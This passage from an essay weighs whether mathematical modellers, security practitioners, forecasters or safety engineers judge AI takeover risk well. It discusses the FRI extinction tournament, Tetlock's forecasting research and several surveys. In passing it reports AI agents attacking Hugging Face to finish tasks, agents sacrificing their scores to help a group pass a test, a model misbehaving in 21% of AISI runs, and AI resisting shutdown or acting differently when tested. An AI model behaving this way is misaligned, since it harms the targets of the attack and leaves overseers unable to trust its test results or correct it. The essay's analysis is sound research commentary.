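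Schneier did not find this comforting. Responding to OpenAI's first disclosure, he had already called the Hugging Face attack "a major security failure" and written that "the implications are real", and not only for one company or model. His position is compatible with most of Cotra's facts. They disagree about what the behaviour will grow into, and the incidents can't settle that, because an agent that will do anything to finish its task and an agent with lasting aims of its own could both have attacked Hugging Face. If both were equally likely to do so, the attack doesn't favour either explanation. The agents that gave up their own scores are the best evidence for something beyond ordinary cheating, but even they were helping the group to pass a test.

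### A trial that counted against alarm

Some fears about AI have found little support when tested. AI models answer written questions about biology very well, which led people to worry that they would help amateurs with the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. In mid-2025, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices for a randomised trial using laboratory tasks that stood in for such work. Some participants could use AI models, while the others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 6.6% of the others.

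Those percentages are four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the groups differ by one success. The trial found no sign that AI made novices much more dangerous, which supports Lindsay's point that there is a long path from information to a weapon. It also shows why demonstrations are worthwhile, because nobody could have learned this from the models' scores on written tests.

But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though these differences may have been due to chance. The models dated from mid-2025, and those of 2026 are considerably more capable, so the result needs repeating. And since the participants were beginners, we can learn little from the trial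 about how much AI would help a trained biologist, or what an AI could achieve by hiring one.

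## Whether either kind of expert has judged such risks well

Until Hong and colleagues ran their trial, people who feared that chatbots would help amateurs make viruses had no good way to find out if they were right. Psychologists who study expertise think that experience improves judgement mainly through this kind of feedback, in which people learn whether their judgements were correct. The length of someone's career in mathematics or security therefore matters less than what it could have taught them about an event that has never happened.

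### When experience teaches

Daniel Kahneman studied the mistakes experts make, while Gary Klein studied fire commanders who seemed to know at once what to do in a burning building. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The situation must be regular enough that what the expert notices is a good sign of what will happen next, and the expert must have practised for a long time with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an expert meets these conditions. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman helped predict which soldiers would do well in officer training by watching them tackle an obstacle together. Reports from the officer school showed that the predictions were little better than guesses, but he and his colleagues felt just as sure of their predictions for the next group.

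A penetration tester judging whether someone can break into a website meets both conditions, since computers are fairly predictable and trying the attack soon shows whether it works. But the test normally ends once the tester gets in, so testers get much less practice at judging how much harm a real intruder would do. None of the feedback elspood got in two decades of finding flaws tested a judgment about whether AI would annihilate humanity.

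Soldiers quickly find out whether the trucks start and the fuel arrives, but they rarely, if ever, fight large battles, and a commander who wins may never learn whether the plan was good or the enemy's was worse. Guards at a nuclear site get even less feedback. Most will retire without facing an armed raid, and nearly every alarm they answer is false, so they learn on ordinary shifts that alarms are harmless. Mock attacks help correct this, but only for the kinds of attackers their colleagues can imitate.

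Modellers get excellent feedback on their mathematics. A colleague may find a gap in a proof in an afternoon, and experienced mathematicians develop a good sense of which conjectures will hold. Feedback on the assumptions comes much more slowly. Turner published his theorem about power-seeking in 2019 and warned readers only in 2023 that it was irrelevant in practice.

Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise: a professional can be skilled at some parts of a job and not at others, often without knowing the limits of that skill. All four of these people are skilled at something related to an AI takeover, but none has any practice judging whether one will happen.

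A modeller could reply that Kahneman and Klein's two conditions apply to intuition, which calculation is meant to avoid relying on. The physicists who checked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air didn't need experience of burning atmospheres. This reply is sound when scientists have measured the inputs or can put safe limits on them. But Carlsmith had to estimate his six probabilities by judgement, so Kahneman and Klein's doubts apply to each of them.

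### Experts away from home

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses the term *epistemic trespassing* for passing judgement on a field in which one lacks competence, usually because one is competent in another. One example in his 2019 paper of that name is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then made claims about vitamin C that medical researchers rejected. Ballantyne points out that people can easily trespass by accident, because many questions need evidence and skills from several fields, and a specialist in one may not notice what they lack from the others.

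The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on machine learning, computer security, biology, war and politics, so anyone who gives a single probability for it is going beyond their expertise. When the chemist Linus Pauling did this with his medical claims, doctors could run trials and show that he was wrong. No group of experts can run such a test for AI takeover, so the fact that forecasters are going beyond their expertise is a reason for everyone to be less certain, but it doesn't tell us whom to believe.

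Specialists can also do badly in their own field. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about twenty years from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics professionally. They did only slightly better than they would have by treating every outcome as equally likely, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend will continue. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed outsiders. How people thought mattered more than what they had studied. Those who explained everything by one big idea, whom Tetlock called hedgehogs, did worse than those he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Both a theorist who deduces the future from ideal agents and a security tester who attributes every incident to a badly configured server may be hedgehogs.

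Tetlock later helped to run tournaments that identified *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the tournament questions were about politics and economics and had answers within a year or two. In his first study, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a forum essay that draws on Tetlock, argues that forecasts beyond five years are almost useless for policy, and that any estimate of existential risk from technology should start at zero because humanity has never gone extinct.

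The warning about long forecasts is fair, but a record of zero human extinctions is a bad starting point, because no living person could observe any other. Our species has survived for about 3,000 centuries. The mathematician Laplace's traditional rule for such records adds one to the number of disasters and two to the number of trials, which gives about one chance in 3,000 per century. Even that figure comes from a period with almost no dangerous technology, so we can't learn much from it about machines that people have only just begun to build.

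### A tournament about extinction

The best attempt to compare specialists with good forecasters on this question is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other, with prizes for good arguments. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

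In her summary of the AI results, Rose Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups were much closer on nuclear war. They disagreed more about AI, in percentage points, than about any other risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

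Participants' reasons resembled the arguments between modellers and practitioners. Those who thought extinction unlikely wrote that the logistics would be extremely hard, that an AI would gain little by hunting down people in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. RAND's researchers later made similar points. More worried participants wrote that an AI would have a reason to act in advance to prevent its shutdown and might need to succeed only once.

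In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants for their forecasts if AGI arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the superforecasters gave 3% and the experts 7%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption, six times with it, and little more than twice for extinction by 2200, so much of the dispute was about timing. In a follow-up in spring 2023, the median chance that AI would do severe harm (such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing) within the next thousand years was 30% among sceptics and 40% among worried participants.

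Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain that, since it has little bearing on viruses or missiles. A general sense of how dangerous the world is probably had some influence on their estimates.

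The tournament's comparison also depends on who counted as an expert. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the tournament partly compared a community that already worried about extinction with one that didn't. A commenter on the announcement noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that those who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most. McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with, and noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

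Alexander's reaction shows how hard it is to use such results. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He found little wrong with the tournament's incentives or the participants' competence, but the sceptics' arguments that McCluskey described seemed weak to him. He therefore lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%, still several times the experts' median.

The format of the question may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, put the risk of extinction at about a millionth of the estimates given in percentages. An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who had thought about probabilities before. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

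The groups differed less about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Someone who thinks another catastrophe is likelier could still give the extra money to AI if they think other people are neglecting it.

### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the progress AI actually made:

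| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result a probability two to four times as high as the superforecasters did. That factor of two to four is a fairer measure of how much better the experts did than the product of the four ratios, about 65 to 1, because the product counts one surprise, the rapid progress of language models, four times.

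These questions tested forecasts of how capable AI would become, which bears mainly on whether it would have the means to take over. They did not test forecasts of whether an AI would try or whether people would stop it, so they don't show that the experts' 3% is also the better estimate of extinction risk. The superforecasters had also estimated the risk if AI advanced further than they expected, and even assuming AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was only 1%.

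The AI experts may also have benefited from a general tendency among experts to expect fast progress in the technology they know best. The climate experts, who were mostly different people, were further from the truth than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slow. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 megatonnes that year, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 and the experts' was 0.60.

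Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule of predicting no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, so asking a group is better than picking one expert.

Forecasting Research Institute staff had hoped to use short-range accuracy to identify whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions so far and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. Even reaching 2100 without extinction from AI would not settle who was right. The superforecasters' median forecast gives that outcome a 99.6% chance and the experts' gives it 97%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of less than 1.03.

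In November 2025 the institute launched a continuing panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025), with superforecasters answering the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, defines AGI strictly, as AI that is better than a top professional at every mainly non-physical job. Assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more doubtful than the experts, giving a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030, compared with the experts' 9%. The panels and definitions differ too much to show that anyone changed their mind, but it is no longer safe to assume that superforecasters expect slower progress than specialists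 do.

The experts' record may not be improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

### What AI researchers know about the argument

Severin Field surveyed AI specialists to find out why they disagree so much about existential risk (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). He emailed the survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two thirds of the respondents whose jobs he could classify were academics, and most of the rest worked in industry or on AI safety.

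Their answers fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether an AI would have goals of its own. Across both clusters, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% said that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth seem to have agreed with both statements, and the 77% doesn't show how many were alarmed.

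Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence. In his results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. His abstract mistakenly says that only 21% had heard of it. Still, most of these specialists could not have explained an idea that the argument for existential risk relies on heavily.

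People who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap looks larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of the respondents who knew that term, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests from results like these that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

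A handful of safety researchers could have produced much of this correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most had come through the same fellowship as Field. Their average answers are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests only seven of them rated these statements. They knew the terms and were very worried. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on the survey's 0-to-4 familiarity scale, while everyone else averaged 1 with a typical spread of 1.2. Combined with the published answers about whether risks are overstated, that would give a correlation of about −0.21 across the sample, even if familiarity with the idea made no difference to opinions within either group. The familiarity figures are invented, so this shows only that the correlation could have arisen this way.

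Even if the link is real, learning about instrumental convergence might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to read about it. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, three of them warnings and one an ordinary news story, and opinions hardly changed. That counts slightly against the idea that knowledge causes concern, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test and only 87 people continued past that point in the survey. A university could run a stronger test by randomly choosing which applicants to admit to an oversubscribed course and surveying both groups a year later.

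Sceptics can use the same method against the people who are worried, but the inference is unreliable either way. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, and a sceptic could just as easily infer that alarm comes from not knowing how the systems work.

None of these surveys compares mathematicians with security practitioners, and no other published survey seems to. FRI sorted people by the risk they studied and by their forecasting record, and Field sorted them into academia, industry and safety research, so a network defender and a number theorist could both appear as academics in his results. Claims that security people are calmer or more alarmed than theorists therefore rest on anecdotes and a few prolific writers. A useful survey would ask both professions separate questions about whether an AI would try to take over, whether it could, and whether people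 would stop it. It would also include some questions that will have answers within a year.

### Perhaps neither is the right judge

Field sorted his survey's statements using a classification of objections by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy argues in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that many well-known sceptics have expertise in the wrong field. He writes that someone who knows everything about cement may know nothing about where to put emergency exits, although both matter in a building. Similarly, a computer vision specialist isn't automatically an AI safety specialist, and a software developer isn't necessarily a security expert.

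The comparison is sensible but limited, because people who plan emergency exits can learn from thousands of fires, while AI safety researchers have no AI takeovers to study. Many of these researchers chose the field because they already feared a takeover, so the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community" that Yampolskiy appeals to partly reflects who joins it. He also warns that AI developers have a financial interest in believing that their products are safe. They do, but researchers whose jobs exist because of the danger also have an interest in believing it is real, though usually a smaller one.

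Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Carlsmith, who also studied the question professionally, began at about 5%. Both work in the right field by Yampolskiy's own test, so we can't use that test to decide which of them to believe.

In a Georgia Tech news release, Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy who has studied information technology for four decades, says that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology", because they concentrate on how the machine works and neglect society and history. In his article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the Journal of Cyber Policy, he calls AGI an illusion that distracts governments from practical regulation.

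Some evidence supports Mueller's complaint. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become good at reading scans, but hospitals still wanted more radiologists. Hinton predicted the technology better than its effect on radiologists, who also talk to patients, answer to regulators and get more work when scans become cheaper. This is only one case, and political scientists did not do well in Tetlock's study either.

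Some of Mueller's reasons for calm are claims about computer science and physics rather than policy, so by his own standard he is speaking outside his field. He says that AI always works towards a goal someone has given it, that apparent disobedience comes from inconsistent instructions, and that the laws of physics rule out an all-powerful machine. His main example is a program in a boat-racing game that scored more by going in circles than it would have by finishing the race. He is right that the designers' reward scheme was at fault, but modellers such as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne expect trouble from that kind of fault. AISI's tests in July 2026 only partly fit his account, since some agents behaved badly even when their instructions were correct.

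Mueller also says that if a machine does something wrong, computer scientists can reprogram it. They can do so only if somebody notices in time, and OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents' attack. How organisations respond to bad news is a question for social scientists, and Mueller could have contributed more by examining it than by relying on the engineers whose judgement he doubts. His strongest point is that an AI depends on people for power and maintenance, but RAND had already made it, and that dependence offers little protection against loss of control.

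Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, would rely on engineers who certify reactors and aircraft. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr separated estimating a risk from deciding how much of it to accept, and thought that in a democracy technical experts should do only the estimating. On this view, modellers and practitioners may both be qualified to estimate the risk from AI, but neither has any special right to decide that a 1% chance of disaster is worth taking.

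Starr recommended that nuclear power expose nobody to a risk of death above about 100 in a million per year, with a design target at least a thousand times lower. The tournament's median forecasts can be put on the same scale because extinction would kill almost everyone. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38% is about 49 in a million per year and the AI experts' 3% is about 385. The experts' figure is nearly four times Starr's upper limit. The superforecasters' figure is below that limit but still hundreds of times his design target. Any concern for future generations would make either risk less acceptable.

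Khlaaf and West would probably object to putting such speculative numbers into Starr's scale. They want engineers to judge a system in a particular use, with evidence that it meets a limit society has agreed on. Aviation regulators, for example, certify specific aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. Safety engineers grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. The lowest of the four standard grades allows failure in 1% to 10% of cases, and the highest in no more than 0.01%. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21%, which would miss even the lowest grade. The comparison is loose, because the grades are for safety equipment in a defined role, but it shows a problem without relying on a theory of superintelligence.

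Showing that a system meets the highest grade is much harder. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and unlike a valve, an AI that can detect that it is being tested may behave differently afterwards.

Khlaaf and West criticise AI companies for confusing safety with a system's intentions. But they define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way, "including due to the system intent itself", which clearly covers an AI that tries to take over. Their methods can show that a developer has not proved its system safe enough for a particular job, but not that extinction is too unlikely to worry about. When Khlaaf and West dismiss extinction as speculation, they are making a forecast, and safety engineering has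 no better record with such forecasts than the professions they criticise.
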